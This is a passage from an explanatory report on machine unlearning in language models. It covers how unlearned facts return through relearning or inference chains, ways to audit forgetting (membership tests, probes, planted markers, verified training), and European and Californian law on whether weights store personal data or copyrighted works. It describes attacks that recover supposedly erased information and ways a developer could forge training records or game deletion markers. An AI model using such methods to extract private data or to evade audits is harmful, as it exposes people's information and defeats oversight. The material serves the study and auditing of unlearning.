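The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild reset (α = 0.25 and no noise) to Google's two-billion-weight Gemma 2 after unlearning on WMDP. Relearning slowed in every configuration, but the average score on a general exam fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this result to too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes a related approach, repeatedly blending the trained weights with random ones. Enough rounds of this would leave the network no different from an untrained one.

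If the old weights allow knowledge to return, moving them further from their original values should help prevent it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50% of the pictures they were supposed to forget, the same as a classifier retrained without those pictures. Further training on only the pictures to be kept raised the unlearned classifiers' recognition of the forgotten pictures to nearly 100%, while the retrained classifier stayed at 50%.

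Two properties of an unlearned classifier's weights predicted how well it would resist relearning. The first was their distance from the original weights (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The second was whether networks with weights on the straight line between the original and new weights also worked well. If they do, further training can easily move the weights back toward the original ones. Methods that Siddiqui and colleagues built on this finding resisted relearning better than any earlier ones.

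The distance measure is useful for designing an unlearning method, but it cannot prove that a fact is gone, because a network with very different weights may hold the same fact in other neurons.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even perfect removal of a page doesn't remove information that can be inferred from the remaining pages. For example, a developer might retrain a model without the page that gives Alice's address, while other pages include the facts that she lives with Bob and that Bob lives at 14 Elm Street. The model can combine these facts and give her address, even though the developer removed exactly the page Alice asked it to remove.

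In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also try to remove such routes. In their example from the Harry Potter novels, a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur is Ron's father and that Arthur is Ginny's father, which together imply that the two are siblings. The researchers rate a chain of reasoning by the fact the model is least confident of. If the model is 90% confident of the first fact and 80% confident of the second, the chain has a strength of 80%, however thoroughly the model has forgotten the direct answer.

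Removing one fact is enough to break a chain. To choose which one, Wang and colleagues treat each fact as a line between two people and look for the set of lines with the lowest total confidence whose removal leaves no path from Ron to Ginny. They use the model's confidence in each fact because they assume that facts with higher confidence are more valuable to keep. Suppose the model also stores the fact that Molly is their mother, with a confidence of 0.7 for Ron and 0.95 for Ginny. There are now two chains, and the best way to break both is to remove the facts that Arthur is Ginny's father (0.8) and that Molly is Ron's mother (0.7), for a total of 1.5.

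But if the model also contains the fact that Arthur and Molly are married, with a confidence of 0.9, a path remains from Ron to his father, then to Molly and then to Ginny. Removing the marriage as well would bring the total to 2.4. Removing the facts about who Ron's parents are gives a lower total, 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, so the model loses two other facts about Ron in order to hide one fact about two people.

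Wang and colleagues tested this on two recent open models, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. The table gives their results for gradient ascent with three forget sets. A score of 0 means the supporting chains are as strong as before, and 1 means all are broken. "Nearby answers" is the share of questions about related facts for which the model's answer did not change.

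| Forget set | Qwen, chains broken | Qwen, nearby answers | Gemma, chains broken | Gemma, nearby answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 facts only | 0.80 | 88.5% | 0.55 | 88.8% |
| Also every supporting fact found | 0.96 | 70.7% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Also the cheapest cut | 0.93 | 74.5% | 0.69 | 90.5% |

The perfect score in the middle row is worthless, because Gemma also lost all its ability on a reasoning test. The cut avoided that collapse but left many more chains intact. In the first row, where Qwen scored 0.80, gradient ascent had also weakened most of the supporting facts, which were not its targets. Some of what looks like deeper forgetting is therefore the usual unintended damage to other knowledge.

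The method can cut only the chains it finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, about half as many as the researchers found with a reference map built from the novels. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell as the number of facts to forget grew, from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues also remove the supporting facts with gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods, and judge the result by multiple-choice answers. Other facts have come back after the same treatment, so these may not be erased either.

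## How can anyone verify that a model has forgotten?

The possible tests depend on what the person checking can see. Alice can only question the assistant and read its answers. An auditor with the developer's permission may also have the weights, and a regulator may be able to demand the training records. More access allows stronger tests, but the address can remain undetected at every level of access.

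### Counting failed questions

The simplest check is to ask for the address many times. If each question has a probability p of drawing it out, and the questions are independent, the probability that n questions all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each question has a 0.99% chance of retrieving Alice's address, the chance that 300 questions all fail is 5%. If Alice asks 300 times and never gets her address, she can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. For n questions, the limit is roughly 3/n, so she would need about three million failed attempts to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

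A limit of 1% is little protection against a persistent stranger. At a success rate of exactly 1%, someone who asks 100 questions has a 63% chance of getting the address. The limit also applies only to the kind of question Alice sampled. If a program produced all 300 questions by rewording one English request, she can't use the result to predict how the model answers requests in Hindi, or prompts that begin with the opening lines of her page. An attacker would choose the questions most likely to work. If a company asks one question about each of 300 other people, the result limits only the average leak rate, and the model could still give out Alice's address every time.

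Lizzo and Heck argue that evaluators should test more access paths and report which ones they tested. They propose three levels of testing. The first uses the original questions, and the second changes their form but keeps their meaning, for example by translating them. In the third, testers try to extract the information, retraining the model if necessary. After unlearning in English, their Llama model passed the test in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. Unlearning the facts in Hindi instead did not carry over reliably to other languages.

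Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because bilingual reviewers checked 400 items in each language and accepted at least 93% of them. Lizzo and Heck also found a component of the weights that several languages shared. Removing it caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a component specific to one language mostly affected that language. The main results come from one unlearning method and invented facts, so they don't establish how often this happens, but they do show that passing a forgetting test in one language is weak evidence of forgetting in another.

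Testing more paths also requires more questions on each. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1% in all five languages tested, a tester can allow a 1% chance of error in each. That requires 459 failures per language, or about 2,300 in total.

### Telling a forgotten text from an unseen one

Alice may also want nobody to be able to tell that her page was ever in the training data. Guessing this from a model's outputs is called membership inference, and researchers use a version of it to test unlearning. An examiner trains a model, makes it unlearn some texts, and tosses a coin to decide whether to give a tester one of those texts or one the model never saw. The tester has to say which it is. If unlearned models behave exactly like models retrained without those texts, no tester can be right more than half of the time on average.

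A tester can also do badly because the test is weak. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual tests were weak because they applied one rule to every example. Suppose a model's error on an unusual sentence is typically 6 if it never saw the sentence and 5 if it unlearned it, while its error on a common sentence is typically 2 if it never saw the sentence and 3 if it unlearned it. No single cut-off sorts all four cases correctly, but a separate cut-off for each sentence does.

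Their own test, U-LiRA, works out a separate rule for each example. The tester trains many models on data that includes the example and makes each one unlearn it, then trains as many models without it. Each model gives the right answer some probability p, which the tester converts into a score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The tester fits a bell curve to the scores of each group and compares the height N of the two curves at the score of the model under test:

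P(unlearned) = N(s; μᵤ, σᵤ²) / [N(s; μᵤ, σᵤ²) + N(s; μₙ, σₙ²)]

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of a group's scores, with u for the models that unlearned the example and n for those that never saw it. Suppose μ_u is 1, μ_n is 3, and both variances are 1. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 scores 1.39, and the formula gives a 77% chance that it unlearned the example.

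Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on different halves of a collection of 50,000 pictures. They ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best of the older tests were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the older test's accuracy fell below 55%, close to guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the older test's.

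The averages hid large differences between pictures. Every method made some of the forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. Fulfilling one person's deletion request can also make other people's data easier to detect. After one method, the test worked better on nearly 70% of the retained pictures, possibly because the method trains the model on them again.

The researchers also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they had written for the experiment. The 300 were split equally among random strings, invented private facts such as a person's salary, and false answers to harmless questions. They then tried to remove each group by further training on the other data. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private facts or the false answers. For the random strings, it dropped after two passes through the data but returned to its original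 level by the tenth, when the model was giving the strings such low probabilities that they stood out.

U-LiRA requires access to the training data and procedure, and the tester has to train dozens of comparison models. That was feasible here because fine-tuning is cheap, but Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4 once. A developer who could afford even one retraining without Alice's page could release that model instead. The result for any one model is also uncertain. Among 100 models that had been through unlearning for one picture and differed only in the order of their training data, the test wrongly indicated that ten had forgotten it. An unlearning method could also produce scores that don't follow a bell curve, which would make the test less accurate without improving the forgetting.

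### Checking a mathematical guarantee

Membership tests can also disprove a claimed guarantee. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) explains that under the (ε, δ) guarantee for certified removal, no tester can be right more than ½e^ε + δ of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the limit is about 55%, so a tester who is reliably right 80% of the time has shown that the claim is false.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) develops a more sensitive version that tests many pieces of data at once. For example, an auditor with 20 batches of data would add a random ten to the training set, apply the unlearning method to them, and try to identify those ten from the resulting model. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten. If the auditor identified all ten correctly in half of all runs, ε would have to be at least 6.1, which means some outcome would be about 430 times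 as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the reverse. The actual audit also accounts for chance in a limited number of runs and lets the auditor skip batches she is unsure about.

The researchers ran such audits on images and on text by Shakespeare. The lower bounds on ε were very small for methods with a proven guarantee, consistent with the proofs. Methods without proofs, such as gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, often had bounds above 50 or 60. At ε = 50, the permitted ratio is about 5 × 10²¹, so a guarantee at that level would be meaningless.

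A small bound means only that this audit found no violation. The auditor has to run the training and the unlearning repeatedly, so the result applies to the method and doesn't show that a company used it properly on the model that answers Alice's questions.

### Planted markers

Outsiders rarely have a retrained reference model to compare with, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions that depend on one "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test of independence instead. Someone who expects to request deletion can also avoid the problem by planting a marker in her data. Alice, for example, could put an invented six-digit code on her page. A model that never saw the code would guess it once in a million attempts, so if the model still produces it after the deletion, the page or a copy of it almost certainly still influences the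 model.

If the model doesn't produce the code, Alice learns much less. It may never have memorised the code, so she has to confirm that it could produce it before the deletion. A marker may also be easier to forget than the information it stands for. The handwritten examples that Hayes and colleagues gave to PaLM 2 were in effect markers of different kinds. After two passes, a check that used only the random strings would have suggested that the model had forgotten, while the invented private facts were still easy to detect.

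A marker also has to be unusual, so a dishonest company can more easily recognise it and treat it differently from the rest of the page. Sarmasarkar and colleagues mention Athena, a 2022 scheme that uses hidden triggers as markers, and later work showing that a dishonest company can game such schemes. Markers are therefore more useful for catching careless companies than dishonest ones.

### Reading activations

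Systems that give identical answers can store different information, so an auditor with access to the weights can learn things that questioning would not reveal. The usual tool is a probe trained on the model's activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used probes in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* to estimate how much information survives unlearning.

They ask how well an auditor could tell from a model's activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Let B be the activations that the text produces in the original model, and U the ones it produces in the unlearned model. I(Y; B) is the information about Y in the original model's activations. The method, called partial information decomposition, splits it and the corresponding quantity for the unlearned model into parts:

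I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

The part unique to B is what unlearning removed. The shared part, which the researchers call residual knowledge, was present before and is still there afterwards. (A further part, which the two equations leave out, is available only to someone who has both sets of activations.)

Goel and colleagues estimate the shared part by training two simple probes together, one on each model's last layer. The probes learn to predict Y and are penalized whenever they disagree about the same text. The residual is the uncertainty about Y without any probe, minus the probes' average error. If half of the texts are from the forget set, this uncertainty is 1 bit. Probes that always gave the correct label a probability of 50% would have an error of 1 bit, leaving a residual of zero. At 66%, the error would be 0.6 bits and the residual 0.4 bits.

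On TOFU, with a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, the residual was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference, 0.26 after NPO, 0.14 after simplified NPO and 0.08 after RMU. It was 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the forget set. Results for two other model families were similar.

The residual also helped predict which models would recover what they had unlearned. The researchers tried to reverse unlearning by briefly fine-tuning the models on harmless examples and by removing a direction from the activations. Across models and methods, the residual's correlation with attack success was 0.60–0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45–0.56 for removing a direction. An existing membership test had lower correlations, at 0.39–0.51 and 0.24–0.44 respectively. The residual therefore accounts for between about a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success, which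 makes it a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how much of a text someone could reconstruct. An auditor could use it to learn that Alice's page was in the forget set, but not to learn what the page said, such as where she lives.

The estimates are also not accurate to the two decimal places reported. The part unique to B and the shared part should add up to I(Y; B). This sum should be the same for every unlearning method, because it depends only on the original model and the texts. But on Llama, the reported values add up to 0.63 for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU.

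### When a probe misleads

A probe gives a false positive when it appears to find information that the model doesn't hold. Suppose an auditor trains a probe to predict people's home cities from a model's activations. Names often correlate with where people live, and the probe may learn that correlation from its own training examples even if the model never learned anyone's city. A large probe can also memorise its examples. Llama's activations at one layer consist of 4,096 numbers, which is enough for even a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of a few thousand texts, including a random one.

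Testing the probe on people it wasn't trained on rules out memorisation by the probe, but it could still be using hints in the names. To rule that out, the auditor needs to train the same probe on a retrained reference model. The residual of 0.002 for the retrained Llama is therefore some of the most valuable evidence in Goel and colleagues' audit. If the probes had only learned to recognise the forget set from its subject matter, they should have done so with the retrained model too. An auditor without a reference model can instead assign each person a random city and train the probe on those. If the probe learns the random cities as easily as the real ones, its success with the real ones is poor evidence about the model.

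False negatives are harder to rule out. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and the model represents "Elm Street" by giving them the same sign. A linear probe, which can only add weighted activations, cannot separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. A probe that multiplies the two activations separates them every time. The auditor can use a more powerful probe, but that also makes false positives more likely.

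RMU's low residual is probably in part a false negative. Deeb and Roger used retraining to recover much of what RMU was meant to remove, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found severe leakage with probes that had to write out the answer. Goel and colleagues used a simpler probe, and only on the last layer, where RMU's scrambling may hide what remains. They acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, so a high residual is good reason to reject a model. But a lower bound can't support their suggestion that a residual near zero could certify unlearning. Relearning tests can sometimes expose information that a probe has missed.

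Goel and colleagues also propose using the probes to make an assistant decline to answer when both indicate that a question concerns the forget set. With RMU, this raised the score on TOFU's standard measure of forgetting from 0.72 to 0.83 without changing any weights, which shows that suppression can improve the result of a test based on answers. The method also requires the developer to keep running the original model, which still holds everything.

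### Why the weights can't prove absence

A regulator might hope to settle the matter with a record of the training, which lists the data used at each step and the weights that resulted. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither the weights nor such a record can prove that a model never trained on a given page. Their argument has five steps:

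1. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the corrections from a batch of examples.
2. Different batches can have the same average. If Alice's page would move a weight by 3 and Bob's by 1, the average is 2, which is also the average for two other pages that would move it by 4 and 0.
3. Large batches from the same source tend to have similar averages, so there is often a batch without Alice's page that moves the weights almost exactly as the original batch did.
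4. Anyone who repeats a training step to check it has to tolerate small differences, because computers round numbers differently. A close enough substitute will pass.
5. A developer could substitute such batches in the record wherever Alice's page appeared. The record would then describe training without her page that ended at the existing weights.

The third step has a mathematical basis. If the corrections from single examples have variance σ², the probability that the average correction from a batch of b examples differs from the overall average by at least d is at most σ²/(bd²). A batch ten times larger reduces this limit to a tenth.

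In a test with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the substitute steps typically ended within about 0.000001 of the recorded weights when each batch had 1,000 examples. The distance stayed below 0.0001 even when the substitutes came from only a sixtieth of the data. Thudi and colleagues tested a sample of individual steps in this one network, and they accept that a stricter check might catch their substitutions. They expect methods of forgery and detection to improve in competition with each other.

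If training can produce the same weights with or without Alice's page, exact unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it followed a particular procedure. This applies to certified removal too, since Alice can rely on its guarantee only if someone checks that the developer ran the certified procedure.

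Weights can still provide strong evidence that a model learned from a page, even though they can't prove that it didn't. The forged record shows that a checker can't rule out training without Alice's page, but not that such training would be at all likely to produce the recorded weights. Each step in the forged record starts from the recorded weights, so the small errors never build up. In a real training run on the substitute batches, each step would start from where the previous one ended, and the weights would probably drift away from the recorded ones. If a model recites the random code from Alice's page, the claim that it never saw the page or a copy isn't credible.

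### Proofs of the procedure

Thudi and colleagues see promise in verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to prove that a given program, run on given inputs, produced a given output. The person checking does not have to repeat the computation and, in some versions, never sees the inputs.

To prove unlearning this way, a developer would first compute a fingerprint for each page in the training data, a short number that changes if the page changes at all. It would then publish one combined fingerprint of the whole collection, so that it could not secretly alter the collection later. To prove that Alice's page is absent, the developer could keep the page fingerprints in numerical order and reveal the two adjacent fingerprints that hers would fall between. Finally, it would prove that running the stated training program on exactly this collection produced the weights it now uses.

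Such proofs usually take far more computation than the work they prove, which is a serious obstacle for large models. Thudi and colleagues expect checking the training to be too expensive for ordinary users as well, and suggest that a regulator could do it for them.

Even a practical proof would depend on honest records of the inputs. If someone changes one comma on Alice's page, its fingerprint changes, and the developer can truthfully prove that the original page is absent while training on the altered one. The page can also influence a model without being in the collection, for example if training starts from weights that an earlier run produced with it. And a developer could train on batches chosen to reproduce the old weights, then give a valid proof of that training. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that verifiable computation needs to be combined with controls on where the data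 came from. A proof about one set of weights also can't establish that the company uses those weights to answer the public, or that it has destroyed the old ones.

A developer whose records are honest may still leave the information in the model. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three image collections and one set of questions and answers in which each item to be deleted had close variants, such as slightly altered pictures or paraphrases. They removed those items but kept the variants. Most unlearning methods left some of the deleted items' influence behind, and so did retraining image classifiers from scratch. For the image classifiers, they checked this by reconstructing training pictures from the model and comparing them with the deleted ones.

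Xu and colleagues regard this as failing the original definition of unlearning, which requires removing all of an item's influence. But a model retrained without a picture can't have been influenced by it. What remains comes from the variants, and whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the person wanted to delete the data or the information. A valid proof that Alice's page was absent from training would be little comfort to her if the training data still included three paraphrases of it.

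The table sets out what each kind of test can establish.

| Claim | Access needed | Best available test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant no longer gives the address | Questions and answers | Several hundred questions on each access path | The success rate is below a stated limit for those kinds of question | Other kinds of question, determined attackers, the contents of the weights |
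| The company has acted on the deletion request | Questions and answers, and a marker planted beforehand | Check that the model could produce the marker before deletion and cannot afterwards | The marker no longer comes out | Whether the rest of the page has gone, and whether the company treated the marker differently |
| Nobody can tell that the page was in the training data | Output probabilities, the training data and many retrained models | U-LiRA | This test does no better than guessing | Stronger tests, and the same information on other pages |
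| The unlearning method meets a stated guarantee | The ability to train and unlearn repeatedly | A mathematical proof, plus an audit that looks for violations | The guarantee holds under the proof's assumptions, and the audit found no violation | Whether the developer used the method correctly on this model |
| The activations no longer carry the information | The weights and a retrained reference model | Several kinds of probe, on every layer of both models | These probes find no more than they do in the reference model | Information in a form that the probes cannot read |
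| The knowledge does not return easily | The weights, the ability to retrain and a reference model | Relearning tests on both models | The knowledge returns no faster or more widely than in the reference model | Longer training, and facts that the method hid separately |
| The model never trained on the page | Training records and a proof of the computation | Verified training, plus checks on where the data came from | The recorded data and program produced these weights | Altered copies, paraphrases, dishonest records and older models that the company has kept |

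## Do data protection and copyright law treat model weights as stored data?

A company may have a legal duty to erase Alice's address even if it cannot prove that its model has forgotten it. That duty depends first on whether the model's weights legally count as storing the address. European privacy regulators have disagreed about this. In November 2025, two courts reached apparently opposite conclusions on a similar question about copyrighted works, within a week of each other.

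### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies. The four most common are that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn the consent the organisation relied on, that the person has successfully objected to the data's use, and that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The other two cover data that another law requires the organisation to erase and data that an online service collected from a child. An organisation that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others who use it that the person wants links and copies removed.

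An organisation can refuse to erase data as far as it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty, public health or legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. The exception for legal claims reflects a concern with preserving evidence, as does the American order to preserve deleted ChatGPT chats.

The GDPR doesn't define "erasure". In 2018, Austria's data protection authority accepted that an insurer could comply by anonymizing a customer's records, provided nobody could reconnect them with him without disproportionate effort. This standard is close to the relative notion of erasure used in computer security.

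Organisations struggle with Article 17 even for ordinary records, where nobody disputes that the data is stored. In a 2025 review coordinated by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), 32 national authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. Recurring problems included data in backups, unclear retention periods and weak anonymisation used in place of deletion.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

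The GDPR applies only to personal data, information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In its July 2024 discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued that a language model does not store personal data.

The argument starts with how models break text into tokens. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", each of which also appears in unrelated words. Training produces weights that reflect how tokens tend to follow one another. The Commissioner regards the tendency of "ller" to follow "Mü" as a fact about language, unconnected to any particular Mia Müller.

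The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has treated internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each can point to a specific person. The Commissioner argues that tokens and the learned relations between them do not point to anyone in this way. The Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training data in full, as a key can with an encrypted text.

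Researchers have nevertheless extracted personal details from models. The Commissioner replies that a model may produce a true detail by coincidence, and that checking whether it did requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. The Court of Justice also disregards means of identification that are illegal or require disproportionate effort, and the Commissioner believes attacks on models may meet both criteria.

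The argument that weights hold only fragments is weak, since every digital record consists of fragments. A database stores the name "Müller" as characters that also appear in millions of other entries, and their arrangement identifies the person. The important question is whether weights contain anything equally specific, and the postcodes that Hu and colleagues recovered after unlearning are good evidence that they can. If somebody can restore one address, it doesn't matter that the full training set is unrecoverable.

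The argument from effort is stronger, because extracting a private detail that appeared on one obscure page may take more work than anyone would plausibly do. But the effort varies with the model and the detail, so this supports a case-by-case test better than a general rule that models store nothing. Alice also doesn't need the training data to recognise her own address in a model's output.

Under Hamburg's view, Alice can ask the operator to erase her address from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but she has no claim against the model itself. "Erasure" then comes closest to the first meaning of deletion, that the system no longer returns the item. Hamburg notes in its paper that Denmark's authority had already concluded in 2023 that a model contains no personal data, comparing it to a statistical report.

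### The EDPB's test

Ireland's authority asked the EDPB to settle the matter, and the Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which it adopted that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data cannot be considered anonymous in all cases. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, even only in terms of probabilities, is insignificant.
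2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They judge each model separately, using the developer's documentation, which can include evidence of how well the model resists attacks.

This test is much closer to the second meaning of deletion, that a stated kind of reader cannot recover the item with a stated amount of effort. It can also distinguish a filter from a change to the weights, because a filter on a chatbot's answers makes a query less likely to produce Alice's address but doesn't stop someone who has a copy of the weights. Repeated questioning can put an upper limit on the success rate, but neither condition specifies how low that limit has to be.

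The Hamburg Commissioner and the EDPB both accept the principle about reasonable means but apply it at different points. The Commissioner concludes that nothing in a model relates to a person, so the available means do not matter. The EDPB treats a model as containing personal data or not depending on whether the data could be extracted. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in a case about coded survey responses that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. The case did not involve AI, but it is consistent with a test that depends on who holds the data.

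*Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, treats the prompt as the means of identification, so a model might contain personal data in one application and not in another, depending on which prompts its users are likely to enter. Nolte, Finck and Meding argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) that models which memorise personal data remain subject to the GDPR after training. Germany's federal commissioner took up the EDPB's view that models may contain personal data, and in 2025 opened a consultation on how to handle such data (BfDI, 2025).

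The two positions also differ on unlawfully trained models. The Hamburg Commissioner holds that violations during training don't affect whether later use of the model is lawful. The EDPB agrees only if the developer has since made the model anonymous. If personal data remains in the model, an authority must consider whether the unlawful training makes later use unlawful too, and a company that deploys someone else's model must have checked how the developer obtained the data. The EDPB adds that authorities can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

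### California's definition

Hamburg's paper prompted Bloomberg Tax to report, in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), that American and European rules might diverge. A month later, California adopted AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025. It amended the state's main consumer privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". The law's examples include compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

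This definition avoids the dispute about how weights store facts, because it depends only on what a system can produce. "Capable" could cover more than the EDPB's test, since a system may be capable of an output that nobody is reasonably likely to obtain. But the law refers to systems, not models, so a company could argue that a reliable filter makes its system incapable of giving out the address.

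California's regulations let a business comply with a deletion request by permanently and completely erasing the information from its existing systems (except archives and backups), removing its link to the person, or combining it with other people's information. Erasure requires more than hiding the information, but AB 1008 doesn't explain how a business would erase it from weights. California's deletion right is narrower than Article 17 because it covers information that the business collected from the consumer and excludes much publicly available information. Alice may therefore have a claim over an address she typed into a chatbot but not over the same address on her public web page.

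### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, questions as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" led ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost word for word.

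The court had to decide whether lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are a reproduction, which requires the copyright owner's permission. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns rather than texts, and that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that contained each song. The court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models (Taylor Wessing's translation, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025) and that the details of how memorisation works did not matter.

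The court inferred from the outputs that the model's weights contained the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. This inference is as sound as one based on a planted marker, and it is a sensible standard of proof because nobody can identify which weights hold a song.

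EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted this exception for preparing training data, but not for memorisation in the model. OpenAI lost on most of GEMA's claims.

This is again the second meaning of deletion, with an ordinary user as the reader. On the court's reasoning, blocking ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics would stop further copies in its answers but leave the copy in the weights. That copy would be hard to prove, because a claimant who can only question the model, and never gets the lyrics back, has no outputs to compare with the song.

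### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of scraping 12 million images from its website to train the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its main copyright claims. Evidence indicated that the training had taken place on servers outside the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, saying it did so because Stability had agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about.

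The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom. English law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it there would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model qualified because Stability had copied the photographs while making it. On 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument as "entirely misconceived". She accepted that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, but described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). In her view, an infringing copy had to have contained a copy at some point. Adde (2026) notes in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, these weights had never contained one.

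Getty's argument therefore concerned the model's history, as the third meaning of deletion does. The court decided that the photographs' influence on the weights was not enough by itself to make the weights an infringing copy. It was not asked to remove the influence of any one photograph.

### Why the results differ

The two decisions are less contradictory than they appear, although Smith's general description of weights is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgment. GEMA had evidence that specific songs came out of the model almost intact, while Getty argued that the whole model was unlawful because of how Stability had made it. A model can contain usable copies of nine songs but not of most of its training data. The courts also applied different laws. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the Munich court read that to include numbers from which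 a song can be regenerated. Smith was interpreting a British provision on dealing in infringing copies.

The type of model may matter too, because an image generator is less likely to memorise any one of millions of photographs than a language model is to memorise lyrics that appear on many pages. But the London result rests on evidence about one model and doesn't establish that image models never memorise pictures.

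American courts have mostly approached this question differently. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about books, considered memorisation only as a risk that outputs might harm the market for the originals, and did not analyse whether the weights were copies.

None of this is settled. OpenAI has appealed the Munich ruling, arguing that it misunderstands how models work (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). In November 2026, Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as ongoing on 23 November.

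The Munich court has since repeated its view. On 31 July 2026, it ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The court found the songs "reproducibly" contained in two versions of Suno's model, which were stored on servers in Germany. This ruling isn't final either. According to the court's press release, published by DATEV as *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA had obtained the disputed outputs by entering each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. Suno blamed the resemblance partly on those prompts. But the lyrics were not at issue in the case, and the prompts, though a strong cue, specified no melody, harmony or rhythm.

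The Court of Justice may not resolve the question soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a publisher's case about news articles in Gemini's answers, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model counts as reproduction. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended leaving the questions about training unanswered because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar added that the mining exception would in principle permit training if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. His opinion does not bind the court (Society for Computers & Law).

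### Orders to delete whole models

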